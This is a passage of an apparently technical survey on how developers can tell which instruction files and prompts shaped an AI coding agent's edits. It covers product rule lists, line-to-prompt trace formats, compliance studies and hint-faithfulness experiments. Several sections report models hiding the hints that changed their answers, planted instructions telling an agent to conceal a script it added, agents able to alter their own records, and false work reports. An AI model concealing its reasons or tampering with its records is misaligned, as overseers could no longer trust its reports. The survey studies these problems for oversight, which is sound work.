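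None of these studies measures whether a description gives the reason for a change. The description "Adds an exchange-rate function with logging, and tests" should score well on all three parts of Gong and colleagues' formula, although it doesn't mention AGENTS.md. Adding "as AGENTS.md requires" could lower the score if the program counted the file name as a claim that the documentation was edited.

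### A count that nobody has published

Nobody appears to have measured how often commit messages name a context instruction. The census suggests using commits to check whether projects follow their own attribution rules, but counting trailers wouldn't show how often a message gives an instruction as the reason for a change.

To study this, researchers could start with signed agent commits in repositories that have an instruction file. They would choose rules that a script can check, as Voria and colleagues did to measure compliance, and keep only the commits that fell under a rule and satisfied it. They would then count the messages that mention the rule's effect and, separately, those that name the rule or its file as the reason.

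Suppose 1,000 commits add a call to an outside service in projects that require logging, and 800 of them log the call. If 540 of those 800 commit messages mention the logging, and 40 of those attribute it to AGENTS.md, then agents disclosed the logging in 67.5% of the 800 commits and its source in 5%.

As with Dhuri's final messages, a text search wouldn't be enough to find those 40, so people would have to read a sample. Many commit messages mention AGENTS.md only because the commit edits it, and the census counted 106,279 commits that changed instruction files. The study would also need the original commits and descriptions of squash-merged pull requests, and should separately report projects that prohibit AI attribution. It would still miss agents whose work carries no AI attribution, and any reasons stored outside the message.

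Comparing commits from before and after a project added the rule would help show whether the rule had any effect. If 780 of 1,000 similar commits already logged their outside calls before the rule existed, most of the 800 would probably have done so without it, and there would have been little to disclose in their messages.

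## Product screens that list the rules in use

A commit message mentions a rule only if its author includes it. Several products also have a screen where the harness lists instruction files. The developer of the exchange-rate function could see there that AGENTS.md had reached the model, which would be a first clue to where the logging call came from.

Some of these screens list the files the harness found in the project, while others list the files it sent to the model with a particular request. A user who confuses the two may blame a rule that the model never received.

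### Files found and files sent

VS Code can show both which instruction files it found and which it sent to the model. Its Agent Customizations editor lists the files found for the selected harness. To check whether a file was sent, Microsoft tells users to start a new chat, ask for a small change and look for the file in the reply's References section, which exists only "where available". The Agent Debug Logs give more detail because they contain the request itself, but users have to set up logging before they make the request they want to examine.

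One of Microsoft's sample files contains rules for Python tests and applies only to paths that match `tests/**/*.py`. If a developer asks for a change to `src/api.py` and the agent opens no test, the Customizations editor still lists the sample file, but nothing prompts the harness to include it. The harness also determines which instruction files a session reads. Selecting a Claude model in a Copilot session does not switch to Claude's harness, so the session still reads the files that Copilot's harness looks for.

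Copilot's command-line version has an `/instructions` command that lists the instruction files found for the current session. GitHub notes that a file restricted to certain paths reaches the model only when Copilot works on a matching file, so the list can contain rules the model never received. Users can switch off individual files there, which makes it easier to repeat a request without a suspect rule. Edits to an instruction file don't take effect in a session that is already running, so someone who opens a listed file may see a newer version than the model received.

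JetBrains AI Assistant lists rules as attachments at the start of a response. JetBrains' *Configure project rules* (March 2026) tells users to expand these attachments to check "whether the rules were applied", but they can show only that the product supplied the rules. Project rules go into every chat session by default, so their presence in the list tells the user little. A listed rule is more informative if it loads only for certain files or only when the model considers it relevant.

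Claude Code's `/context` command breaks down the model's input by category and lists the instruction files that loaded at launch under "Memory files". In fullscreen mode, users have to type `/context all` to see the individual items. Anthropic points out that the breakdown leaves out instruction files in subdirectories because those load later. When one of them loads, the terminal prints a line with its path. A similar line appears when Claude Code finds no CLAUDE.md and reads AGENTS.md instead. The `/memory` command also has entries for files that don't exist yet, so an entry there doesn't mean that a file was loaded.

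For a lasting record, users can set up a hook, a command that Claude Code runs automatically at a fixed point in its work. According to Anthropic, the `InstructionsLoaded` hook can log which instruction files load, when they load, and why, for example because the agent opened a file in a certain directory. The log doesn't record why the model wrote a particular line.

OpenAI advises Codex CLI users to check the tool's log to see which instruction files loaded. They may need to, because the files that load depend on where the session started. According to Microsoft's guide, Codex loads the instructions in the `tests` directory only if the session starts there, so opening a test file in the editor is not enough.

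| Product and place | What it lists | When | Level of detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| VS Code, Customizations editor | Instruction files found for the selected harness | At any time | File |
| VS Code, References | Instruction files included in the request | With a reply, where available | File |
| VS Code, Agent Debug Logs | The request sent to the model | After a request, with logging set up | Text of the request |
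| Copilot CLI, `/instructions` | Instruction files found for the session | On command | File, with an on-off switch |
| JetBrains AI Assistant, attachments | Rules supplied for the reply | With a reply | Rule |
| Claude Code, `/context` | Instruction files loaded at launch | On command | File |
| Claude Code, line in the terminal | Instruction file from a subdirectory | When it loads | File |
| Claude Code, `InstructionsLoaded` hook | Instruction files, with the time and reason for loading | As each one loads, with the hook set up | File |
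| Codex CLI, log | Instruction sources loaded | When the user opens the log | Source |
| Cursor (now Grok Build), context tray | Combined size of the rules | After the first message | One total |

### How Cursor's list became a total

Cursor's users have been asking for a reliable list of active rules since at least 2025. That year, a user of version 1.5.9 complained in the forum thread *The Chat seems to display picked rules randomly* that the agent sometimes seemed to apply a rule that the chat didn't display. A staff member replied that the indicator gave an overview of the rules available to the agent and did "not track precisely what rules are active in the current chat". Staff replied to a similar request, *Display Rules being used by the Agent*, that Cursor had no such feature and that they would pass on the idea.

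In January 2026, a user complained in *Diminishing transparency in context usage indicator!* that the display had become worse. The user wrote that before version 2.0, every attached rule had appeared as a badge that opened the rule when clicked. Now a tooltip listed a few of the 17 attached rules with a count of 13 more, and sometimes it listed none. The old badges may have been less reliable than the user remembered, since staff had already said that the indicator in version 1.5.9, which also came before 2.0, didn't track which rules were active.

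A thread from around March, *Cannot see full list of active rules*, shows how hard it was to diagnose a problem with so little information. The user had 35 rule files totaling about 24,000 tokens. With no file open, Cursor reported about 25,000 tokens in use, and the tooltip listed rules that should have applied only to C# files. Either the tooltip was wrong or Cursor was loading rules it should have left out. The token count suggested that Cursor was loading them, but it wasn't conclusive because Cursor's own system prompt also uses tokens. Staff agreed that it looked like a bug and added that the tooltip, the only way to see active rules, didn't show all of them when there were many.

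Another user concluded in *Show which rules are injected into prompts* that there was no reliable way to confirm which rules a request had included. When a user reported ignored rules in *Auto mode doesn't pay attention to rules*, Cursor's staff replied that either the rules had not loaded or the model had not followed them. The user had no way to look up which had happened, but the company could investigate using the request's identifier, which staff asked the user to provide.

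Cursor 3.3, released in May, added a breakdown of the model's input by category. Users welcomed it in *Context Usage Breakdown*, but one asked where to find the attached rule files, since the list that used to appear on hover was gone. Staff replied that they were working on a more detailed view, which arrived in June with version 3.7. *Canvas Design Mode and Context Usage Report* describes this view as an interactive report on where tokens go.

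The report was available only briefly. A user of version 3.12.17, from July, found that the button for opening it had disappeared. Staff explained in *Context Usage tray shows breakdown but no "View Report"* that they had temporarily switched the report off on Cursor's servers, for every version, for performance reasons. They said it had been the only place with details of individual items. As of late November, the thread contained no date for its return.

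The remaining screen is a tray that opens when the user clicks the ring beside the message box. Cursor's *Prompting agents* lists the tray's eight categories, one of which is "Rules". The tray shows a single token total for that category, and the total leaves out some of the rule text the model reads. When a rule applies only if the agent finds it relevant, the tray counts the rule's short description under "Rules". If the agent then opens the rule, the tray counts its text under "Conversation". Suppose the logging rule has a description of 20 tokens and a text of 300. It adds 20 tokens to "Rules" whether or not the agent opens it. If the agent does open it, the other 300 are counted with the user's messages, the agent's replies and tool results.

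Cursor also has a Customize page, where users can see "all rules and their status", according to Cursor's *Rules*. The page helps users find a rule that somebody has switched off, but it doesn't show which rules applied to a particular request.

Cursor became Grok Build on 30 November 2026, under SpaceX's ownership. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that the product keeps Cursor's agent harness. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026) that the company has completely rewritten the window for working with agents and begun a public test of it. The changes it describes concern speed, memory use and running many agents at once. Unless the new window also brings back a list of the rules in use, users can see how much of the model's input the rules take up, but not which rules they are.

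### Rules that announce themselves

Some users have worked around the missing list by instructing the model to name the rules it was given. In *Rules not being applied automatically?*, a Cursor user began each rule with an instruction to start the answer with "I am in" and the rule's name. When the user then asked for the date, the reply named six sources, including the user's personal rules, two project rules and a notepad added to the chat.

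If the model would be very unlikely to produce the marker otherwise, its appearance is good evidence that at least that part of the file reached the model. A made-up word would work better than "I am in testing rules", which a model might write after seeing only the name of a file. The evidence is strongest in the first reply of a new chat, because later the model could copy the marker from its earlier replies even if the harness no longer included the rule.

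A missing marker is harder to interpret. The harness may not have loaded the file, or the model may have received it and ignored the request to announce it. Cursor's staff wanted to separate these same two possibilities, and a missing marker doesn't help the user do that. The forum user also took the order of the names as evidence of the order in which Cursor had called the rules, but the model wrote the list and could have arranged the names differently.

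The marker doesn't show that the rest of the rule had any effect either. Writing "I am in logging rules" and adding the logging call are separate instructions, so a model can follow the first and not the second. Even when the announcement is accurate, it is text the model generated rather than a log of the rules in use.

A broader rule, such as "list every rule you are using", is weaker evidence than a marker. The resulting list depends on what the model counts as using a rule, and it can include files the model has not read. But markers cover only the files that someone has marked. An attacker is unlikely to add one to a planted rule, so a reply that lists only trusted sources could still have been shaped by a planted one.

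### What a listed file proves

If the References section lists AGENTS.md beneath the reply about exchange rates, the developer learns that the harness included the file, but not which of its rules affected the reply. Voria and colleagues extracted an average of 24 candidate instructions from each version of an instruction file, so a single listed file can contain about two dozen instructions that might explain the reply.

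The harness may not have sent the whole file. Claude Code removes certain comments from CLAUDE.md before giving the text to the model, so that maintainers can leave notes for each other. It also shortens instruction files that load during a session if they are too long. The limit is 40,000 characters for models with a context window (the most text a model can take in at once) of 200,000 tokens. The model then receives the beginning of the file and a note telling it to read the rest. Until it does, a rule near the end has no influence, even though the file has loaded. A second marker at the bottom of the file might reveal this, since the one at the top would still reach the model. The file can also contain hidden characters, which its reader can't see and a list of file names doesn't show.

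The model may also ignore a rule that it receives. Voria and colleagues' compliance scripts, from November 2026, give an idea of how often this happens. The researchers started with 621 versions of instruction files from projects that use Copilot, Claude Code or Codex, and had a language model write the scripts. Instructions such as "Run the linter" got no script because the finished files don't show whether an agent followed them. The researchers could test 2,053 instructions, each on commits that agents made while the version of the file containing it was in force.

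| Result across the commits checked | Instructions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Followed every time | 1,116 | 54.4% |
| Followed sometimes | 171 | 8.3% |
| Never followed | 766 | 37.3% |

If these shares applied to a listed file with 24 checkable rules, about nine of the rules would have had no visible effect on the code, and the developer could not tell from the list which ones.

Half of the instructions had three or fewer relevant commits, and 540 had only one, so the result for those 540 could only be "every time" or "never". If agents followed a rule at random half the time, one of these two results would occur in a quarter of cases with three commits (2 × 0.5³) and in about 6% with five. But among instructions with at least five commits, 86.2% were still at one extreme or the other, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the split.

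The commits for a given rule aren't independent, however, because they come from the same project and often involve similar files. The scripts received complete files from before and after each commit, but no separate record of which lines had changed. A script that checked the whole file could repeatedly fail an agent for an old violation the agent had never touched, or pass it for code somebody else had written correctly. This could produce extreme results even if the agent's own additions varied.

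The scripts also contained errors. One of the researchers checked 94 of them by hand and found that 67 (71.3%) implemented the rule correctly. The most common mistake was treating an example in the instruction file as a requirement, which made the script too strict. Other scripts were too lenient because they counted a rule as followed whenever they found nothing to check. Voria and colleagues tried to prevent this by testing each rule only on commits that changed relevant types of file. The two kinds of error push the results in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. The 37.3% figure is therefore inexact, though it suggests that agents fail to follow many rules.

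The study also matched each commit to the instruction file in the repository at the time, not to a record of what the harness had loaded, so some rules that agents never followed may never have reached the model. A list such as VS Code's References could have distinguished those rules from ones that the model received but didn't follow. Such lists are most useful for making this distinction. If the list shows that AGENTS.md was missing from the request, the file's author can stop rewording the rule and find out why the file didn't load.

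Copilot followed the average instruction in 66.0% of relevant commits, compared with 52.2% for Claude Code and 51.2% for Codex. The gap between Copilot and Claude Code remained when the researchers excluded instructions with few commits. The projects and their rules also differed, so these figures are a poor ranking of the products. But they do show that a tool can give a detailed account of what it loaded, as Claude Code does, without following instructions more closely than other tools.

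Agents might also have satisfied some of the 1,116 rules without being told, which neither a list nor a compliance check can reveal.

### Instructions that a list of rules leaves out

Even a complete list of rules can omit the instruction that shaped the code, because the harness lists only what it treats as a rule. Suppose AGENTS.md contains nothing about logging, but the agent reads an issue (a task or bug report on the project's page) where someone has written "log every call to an outside service". The agent adds the logging call. The developer opens AGENTS.md, which the References section lists, and finds no such rule, so the call looks like a quirk of the model.

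The issue's text entered the model's input when the agent read it while working. Cursor's tray puts tool results under "Conversation", and Claude Code's breakdown has a similar category for messages. The same applies to code comments, web pages and build files, such as the Makefiles in Gray Swan's competition. An attacker who knows that users check the list of rules has a reason to plant instructions elsewhere.

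Legitimate instructions can take the same route. A list of automatically loaded files would probably have left out the STYLE.md that Mohammadi and colleagues' agents followed consistently. It could also leave out AGENTS.md when a project's CLAUDE.md tells Claude in ordinary words to read it, since Anthropic says Claude then sees AGENTS.md only if it decides to open the file. A user who checks only the files that loaded at launch would find CLAUDE.md and could miss the document containing most of the rules. Barbaste and colleagues describe how Gemini CLI delivers subdirectory instructions inside tool output, which makes the boundary between a rule and other text even less clear.

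Claude Code also saves notes from earlier sessions, including a user's corrections and preferences. A developer may forget having once asked for more logging, while the note still affects new code. The screen may show a message such as "Recalled 2 memories", which gives the number of notes but not their content. Users can open the notes, which are plain text files, through `/memory`, but they would first have to suspect that a note had affected the code.

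Developers can also look for such instructions in the agent's tool activity, which shows the files and pages it opened. Microsoft recommends reviewing this activity, along with the changes, when testing a rule. A long session can involve dozens of files, most of which contain no directives. The Agent Debug Logs narrow the search to the request sent to the model, which includes text from any source. But they don't mark the sentence that led to the logging call, so the developer still has to find it among the source code, test results and conversation, and then work out whether the model would have added the call without it.

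## Records that link lines of code to prompts

Most of the screens in VS Code, Claude Code and Cursor show information about a session that is still open. Someone who finds the logging call a year later needs a stored link from that line to the session that produced it. Git's `git blame` command already shows which commit last changed each line of a file. A *trace record* adds the model that wrote the line and the conversation or prompt it came from.

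### From a line to a conversation

Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a proposed common format for such records. Cursor published version 0.1.0 as a request for comments in January, and it was still at that stage in November. In April, the consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) put it in the "Assess" category of its technology guide and reported early support from two coding agents, Cline and OpenCode, and from the attribution tool Git AI.

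A record for the exchange-rate function could look like this. The format is Cursor's and the values are invented:

```
{
  "version": "0.1.0",
  "id": "6f1c2a34-8b7d-4e21-9a55-0c3d7e9b1f42",
  "timestamp": "2026-03-10T09:15:00Z",
  "vcs": { "type": "git", "revision": "(commit identifier)" },
  "files": [{
    "path": "src/rates.py",
    "conversations": [{
      "url": "(link to conversation 81)",
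      "contributor": { "type": "ai", "model_id": "example/model-1" },
      "ranges": [{
        "start_line": 12,
        "end_line": 31,
        "content_hash": "murmur3:5d20c7e1"
      }]
    }]
  }]
}
```

The record identifies a commit, a file in that commit, a conversation that contributed to the file, the model, and the lines that the conversation produced. The content hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the text of all those lines, which lets a tool recognise them after they move. Changing any character in the 20 lines gives a different hash.

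Cursor describes three steps for looking up a line:

1. Use `git blame` to find the commit that last changed the line.
2. Look up the trace record for that commit and file.
3. Find the range that contains the line.

Suppose the logging call was on line 20 when the agent wrote it, and later commits added 40 lines above it. The call is now on line 60, but the record still lists lines 12 to 31, because its numbers refer to the file as it was at the recorded commit. Before the third step, a tool therefore has to convert 60 back to 20, which `git blame` can do. This is harder if somebody has since reindented the function, because `git blame` then returns the reindenting commit and the lookup never reaches the conversation about exchange rates.

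A valid record can also omit the commit, the model and the conversation. The smallest example in the specification shows only that AI wrote lines 1 to 50 of a file. The draft's schema accepts only version numbers with two parts, so a strict checker would reject the "0.1.0" in Cursor's own examples. Cursor lets each tool decide where to store the records and what to do when developers rewrite a project's history.

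### The missing field for instruction files

Agent Trace has no field for the instruction files that the harness loaded. A reader could learn about them in three ways, each depending on what the product saves. The linked conversation might include the text that the harness added to the user's request. The optional list of "related" resources could link to the instruction file, although Cursor's examples link only to sessions and prompts. Each record also has a `metadata` section where vendors can put anything.

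The following addition to the record above illustrates how a vendor might use that section. It is not part of Agent Trace:

```
"metadata": {
  "com.example.instructions": [
    {
      "conversation": "(link to conversation 81)",
      "path": "AGENTS.md",
      "hash": "sha256:e41b07...",
      "loaded": "2026-03-10T09:02:00Z"
    },
    {
      "conversation": "(link to conversation 81)",
      "path": "(home directory)/rules.md",
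      "hash": "sha256:77c9d2...",
      "loaded": "2026-03-10T09:02:00Z"
    }
  ]
}
```

Each entry repeats the conversation link because the metadata belongs to the whole record, which can cover several conversations.

With these entries, a developer could check whether the logging rule was in the model's input when it wrote line 20. They would hash each old version of AGENTS.md in Git until one matched, then read that version. If it predates the logging rule, AGENTS.md can't explain the call. If it contains the rule, the rule was loaded, though the model might have added the call without it. Recording when each file loaded is useful because some files load during a session, after the agent has written part of the code.

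Claude Code doesn't always send the whole file, so a hash of the text the model received may not match any version in Git. A record could include one hash for the file and another for the text sent. Unless somebody had kept a copy of the personal file in the home directory, its hash would show only that some particular text had loaded, not what the text was.

Claude Code's `InstructionsLoaded` hook already provides most of what such a record requires. Cursor has published sample code that uses a hook in Cursor or Claude Code to write a trace record whenever a file changes. Combining the two would probably take a modest amount of work.

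### Tracybot: keeping the discussion before the edit

A link to a prompt is of little use if the prompt is "go with the first option". *Tracybot* (Albu, Rosa and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with an open-source tool for VS Code that works with Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode. The tool creates "Tasklets", each of which groups the prompt that changed the code with the earlier prompts that planned the change, the agent's responses and the resulting edits.

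Tracybot uses OpenCode's separate planning and building modes to tell planning prompts from building prompts. For Claude Code and Codex, it treats up to five earlier prompts that changed no files as the plan. This rule would leave out a sixth planning prompt, and it could include an unrelated question from earlier in the session.

Tracybot identifies the lines the agent wrote by saving snapshots of the project's files just before and just after the agent edits them, then comparing the two. It stores the snapshots as hidden commits that never appear in the normal history. When the developer commits, Tracybot attaches a *Git note* that links the commit to its snapshots. Git stores this short text separately, so adding it doesn't alter the commit or its message. Tracybot then shares the notes and only those snapshots that concern committed files, so discarded experiments stay on the developer's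 machine.

Developers often *rebase* their work, replaying their commits on top of a newer version of the project. Each replayed commit gets a new identifier, so a note attached to the old one would be lost. After the rebase, Tracybot runs a script that attaches a new note to the rewritten commit. It also handles the reindented function better than a plain lookup, because it still attributes an edited block of code to the agent if the block is similar enough to the old version (above 0.75 on a text-similarity score called BLEU). The viewer also lists earlier Tasklets that changed the same line.

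Albu and colleagues showed a first version to a focus group of five practitioners and two students, then surveyed 24 people about the revised tool. On a scale where the top score was 6 and a 4 was only just above the middle, 21 respondents (87.5%) gave the Tasklet a 4 or higher for representing clearly what the developer wanted, and 17 (70.8%) gave the interface a 4 or higher for being intuitive. In four of five sample cases, more than 83% agreed with Tracybot's output on who had written the code.

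None of the participants used Tracybot. Survey participants judged screenshots, and 19 of the 24 had at most two years of professional experience. The results therefore show that people found the idea understandable, but not how often Tracybot finds the right prompt in a real project or whether reading a Tasklet helps a reviewer understand a change. Albu and colleagues propose testing whether it helps reviewers by having developers review changes with and without the tool.

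Even a perfect Tasklet might not show why the logging call was added. Albu and colleagues describe saving the developer's prompts and the agent's responses, but not the instruction files. A reader who clicked on the call would see the request for an exchange-rate function and the agent's reply. Unless the reply mentioned AGENTS.md, the call would look like the agent's own idea.

### What each tool links, and what it leaves out

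Git AI also compares files before and after the agent's work. A hook runs after each tool call that can change files and marks the new lines as the agent's. When the developer commits, Git AI writes a Git note that lists which lines came from which session, along with the agent, the model, the human author and a link to the full session. It moves the notes when developers rebase or squash commits.

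Cursor Blame, a feature of Cursor's Enterprise plan, adds the model and a summary of the conversation to each line. It is off until a team administrator enables it. PromptTrace, a VS Code extension that Albu and colleagues compare with their own tool, links each line to the single prompt that introduced it.

| Tool | What it links to a line | What the reader sees | Does it record loaded instruction files? |
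|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Trace | A conversation, with an optional link | Depends on the product | No field for them |
| Tracybot | A Tasklet | Full prompts and responses | Not among the items it saves |
| Git AI | A session and, in newer versions, a tool call | A summary or the full session | Not in the note, and not listed among the contents of its traces |
| Cursor Blame | A conversation | A short summary | Not mentioned in Cursor's guide |
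| PromptTrace | One prompt | The prompt and its diff | Not in Albu and colleagues' description |

As of October 2026, Albu and colleagues list Git AI as linking lines of code to whole sessions. Git AI's *Changelog* describes a finer link, to the exact tool call that produced the line, and calls the older link too coarse to be useful. Readers can use the tool call to find the edit that created a line, but the reason for that edit may appear much earlier in the session.

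These records include some instructions because the agent opened the file itself. Git AI's *Track AI Code all the way to production* lists tool calls, prompts and responses among the contents of a trace. If the agent opened STYLE.md, as it did in Mohammadi and colleagues' experiments, the trace should show that step. If the harness loaded AGENTS.md before the first prompt, there was no tool call to record. The product screens list the files the harness loaded but miss those the agent opened. A developer with both a session record and a list of loaded files could therefore check most of the places an instruction might have come from.

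Simpler approaches also focus on prompts. The small tool described in whogitit's *Data Formats* writes the session, the model, the text of each prompt and the affected files into a Git note. Spinellis, in *Documenting AI-generated code commits* (2026), suggests that developers add headers for the tool, model and prompts to the commit message, and allows others. A team could add a header for instruction files, but someone would have to fill it in.

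One research system, *TraceCoder* (Alssadi, Syed and colleagues, 2026), does record a reason for each change. It has a model write, test and repair a program, and it stores the failed test behind every revised piece of code. This is possible because the system sends the model one failure at a time, so each repair can be matched to the failure that prompted it. An instruction file gives the model all its rules at once. No event marks when the logging rule takes effect, so a record of events can't separate its effect from those of the other rules in the file. Separating them requires comparing runs with and without the rule.

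### Signed records of whole sessions

Several proposals for standard session records have gone to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. In *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026) define a format that lists everything in a session in order: user and agent messages, tool calls and their results, reasoning, and system events. The format also links lines of code to conversations, in a section structured almost the same way as Agent Trace, but they had not tried that section on real sessions when they published the first version.

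Their proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that expires within six months. The first version expired on 29 August 2026, and Birkholz and colleagues issued a second dated 31 August. The proposal is not a standard, and companies are not required to use it.

This format also has no dedicated entry for instruction files, but developers can define new kinds of system event, so a product could add an "instructions loaded" event without changing the format. The draft already suggests using events to log changes to the system prompt.

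Without such an event, a reader of the record might conclude that the developer had typed the logging rule. Claude Code and Codex CLI deliver instruction files in a user message. If a recorder copied that message, AGENTS.md would appear as a "user" entry, which the draft defines as input from a human or another agent.

A common format can't supply details that a product never saved. Birkholz and Heldt (2026) examined 1,452 sessions from five coding agents while designing the common format described in *Verifiable Agent Conversations*. Cursor's logs lacked timestamps, session identifiers and model names, so the conversion software had to generate an identifier and enter the model as "unknown".

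The format also allows for a digital signature, which identifies who signed the record and exposes any later change to it. Birkholz and colleagues state that a valid signature doesn't guarantee that the contents are true and can't reveal changes made before signing.

### Storage, privacy and monitoring

Some people surveyed about Tracybot worried about how much space the records would take up in large repositories. Git AI avoids much of this by keeping sessions outside Git and storing only line ranges and a few details in the note. Alssadi and colleagues report that their databases typically took up 52 to 68 KB and the largest 480 KB, but those were for small programming exercises. Git AI also found that in repositories receiving about 1,000 commits an hour, simultaneous uploads caused some users' notes to disappear, so it now offers to keep the notes on a separate server.

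Privacy is harder, because developers paste passwords, customer data and confidential plans into prompts, and tool results can also contain them. Git AI's *Prompt + Context Store* describes filters that remove or flag secrets and personal data before storage. whogitit redacts passwords and keys automatically and can delete old records. Another IETF proposal would let someone remove one sensitive entry and keep the rest of the session. They would have to remove it before signing the record or sign the record again, because any change after signing invalidates the signature.

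Recording hashes of the loaded instruction files would expose less than recording whole conversations. The hashes would identify only which versions of the files were loaded, but a team that decides against storing prompts could still keep them as a useful record of its rules.

Survey participants also warned that companies could use the records to monitor developers. The concern is realistic, since Cursor advertises Cursor Blame partly as a way to track AI use across a team, and Git AI gives team leads a dashboard with usage patterns, contributors and live activity. According to Git AI's changelog, only the person who created a session can read the raw transcript. This protects developers but prevents a colleague from reading the prompt behind the logging call. According to the description of the store, however, anyone who can read the repository can view its summaries or raw prompts. A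 team has to choose between keeping sessions private and letting reviewers use them.

### Links that stop working

Code often outlasts the service that helped write it. An Agent Trace record is only as useful as its link to the conversation, which works as long as the company keeps the conversation and its address. Cursor Blame also depends on the company, because it fetches its data from Cursor's servers. In the forum thread *Cursor Blame missing Agent Conversation summary*, a user could see which models had contributed to a commit, but the conversation summary was empty and had no link to the conversation. The user wanted to use the feature to review pull requests but found it much less useful without the prompts.

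Birkholz and colleagues recommend keeping session records for at least 12 months, based on the retention periods in several regulations. A coworker who asks about the logging call after two years may find a valid link to a deleted session. Tracybot reduces this risk by sharing its records through the repository, but this gives everyone with access to the repository a copy of the conversation. Another IETF draft proposes an address for each prompt based on the agent, the session and the time. A tool would look up the address in the session logs on the developer's machine, so the lookup would not depend on a vendor's website, but it would fail once those logs were gone.

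### Records written by the software they describe

Birkholz and colleagues warn that an agent that controls its own recording can omit or falsify entries. Their format therefore names the recording software separately from the agent, so that readers can decide how far to trust it. IETF's *Agent Record* (2026) goes further by having independent witnesses countersign a log that software can only add to. The witnesses can show that nobody rewrote the log afterwards, but not whether the first version left out the instruction file.

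Tracybot and Git AI offer a partial answer because they compare files instead of asking the model what it changed. If a planted instruction told the agent not to mention a script it added, as in Pillar's demonstration, the comparison should still attribute the script's line to the agent. This works only if the agent doesn't alter the records. Git AI keeps its working data and notes in the project's Git directory by default, and an agent with permission to run commands there could change them.

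Ordinary software changes can cause gaps too. GitHub's Copilot CLI, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor each changed how they name or use their editing tools. Git AI reports that each change stopped it from tracking that agent's edits, without warning, until it updated its software. During those periods, an agent could easily have written a line that has no record.

*Same mission, bigger stage* (Four Signals, 2026) reports that by mid-September 2026, OpenAI had hired Git AI's founders to help measure what companies gain from Codex. Git AI's website now describes it as part of OpenAI, so one company makes both a leading coding agent and a tool that records what agents wrote. Git AI's extension is open source, so outsiders can check how it assigns lines to agents. They can't use it to check which instructions shaped those lines unless it starts recording the instruction files.

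## Testing which instruction caused an edit

A trace record or a list of loaded rules can show that AGENTS.md was in the model's input when the agent wrote the logging call, but not that the call would be missing without the rule. Asking the agent why it added the call doesn't show this either. The agent would probably name AGENTS.md, because the rule is still in its input and fits the question, but it could give the same answer if it had copied the call from a neighbouring module.

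Checking what an agent did is easier than checking why it did it. Yang and colleagues began their study of false work reports with sessions in which a user challenged a claim and the agent admitted that it was inaccurate or unsupported. A session log can show whether such a claim was true, but no log records why the agent wrote a particular line of code. The agent's own explanation is even less reliable during an attack. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) warns that a compromised model can invent a justification for a harmful action afterward.

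### Hints planted in test questions

Researchers can check a model's stated reasons by supplying a reason themselves. They ask a multiple-choice question once without a hint and once with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a line saying that a professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch. The researchers then check whether the model mentions the hint in its reasoning.

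acknowledgement rate = switches to the hinted answer where the reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all switches to the hinted answer

Unlike the disclosure rate for coding assistants, this rate counts only answers that the hint seems to have changed.

Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues used this design in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), with six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the answers that the hint had changed, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Models trained with reinforcement learning to exploit hints for a reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. These models are now well out of date, but researchers have since repeated the experiment on newer ones.

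Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions with the same six kinds of hint. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size was a poor predictor of the rate. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost double its earlier result. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit this time, that the judge accepted more kinds of acknowledgement, and that the provider may have updated the model. A model's rate in one of these tests is therefore, on its own, weak evidence of how it would behave in another.

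The kind of hint also mattered. Models acknowledged 79.4% of hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own answer from an earlier conversation. Young also cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A sensible rule in AGENTS.md resembles a helpful hint more than a stolen answer key, so models may be least likely to mention the kind of rules that developers write.

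Those rates describe the reasoning, which users of coding assistants often see only as a summary. Young searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for keywords linked to each hint:

| Model | Reasoning mentioned the hint | Final answer mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3% | 79.9% |
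| Average of all 12 | about 87.5% | about 28.6% |

Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression. At least part of it has a simpler explanation. The prompt told the model to select exactly one answer, and a reply of little more than a letter leaves no room to mention anything else. A coding agent's closing summary has that room, but the table still shows that a rule discussed in the reasoning may not appear in the reply.

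### Newer models and harder hints

*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) covers the most recent of these experiments, which tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model answered 60 science questions that it could usually get right unaided. The simple hint was a wrong answer in a block of metadata above the question. To allow for chance, Dhoot and colleagues took the share of questions on which a model chose the planted answer without acknowledging the hint, then subtracted the share on which it chose that answer with no hint. The result was positive for every model, ranging from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron to 38 for GPT-5.5.

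How often a model followed hints did not predict how often it concealed them. Gemini 3 Flash followed simple hints most often but was in the middle of the range for concealment, while GPT-5.5 concealed the most and followed hints only moderately often. Similarly, in Gray Swan's competition, how well a model resisted planted instructions did not predict how well it reported them.

Dhoot and colleagues also tried hints that a model had to work out, for instance by converting letters to numbers and taking a remainder. Most models rarely followed these hints without showing the calculation, doing so barely more often than chance would predict. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of them, but almost always openly. The explanation, first proposed in 2025, is that a model can't do a long enough calculation without writing it down. But models often wrote out the steps even when they could have solved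 the hint without them, so necessity isn't the only reason they do it.

Following the instruction "Log every call to an outside service" takes no calculation. In this respect it resembles the simple hints, which a model can follow without leaving any trace in its reasoning. A rule that gives a formula for the delay between retries would be more likely to appear in the reasoning.

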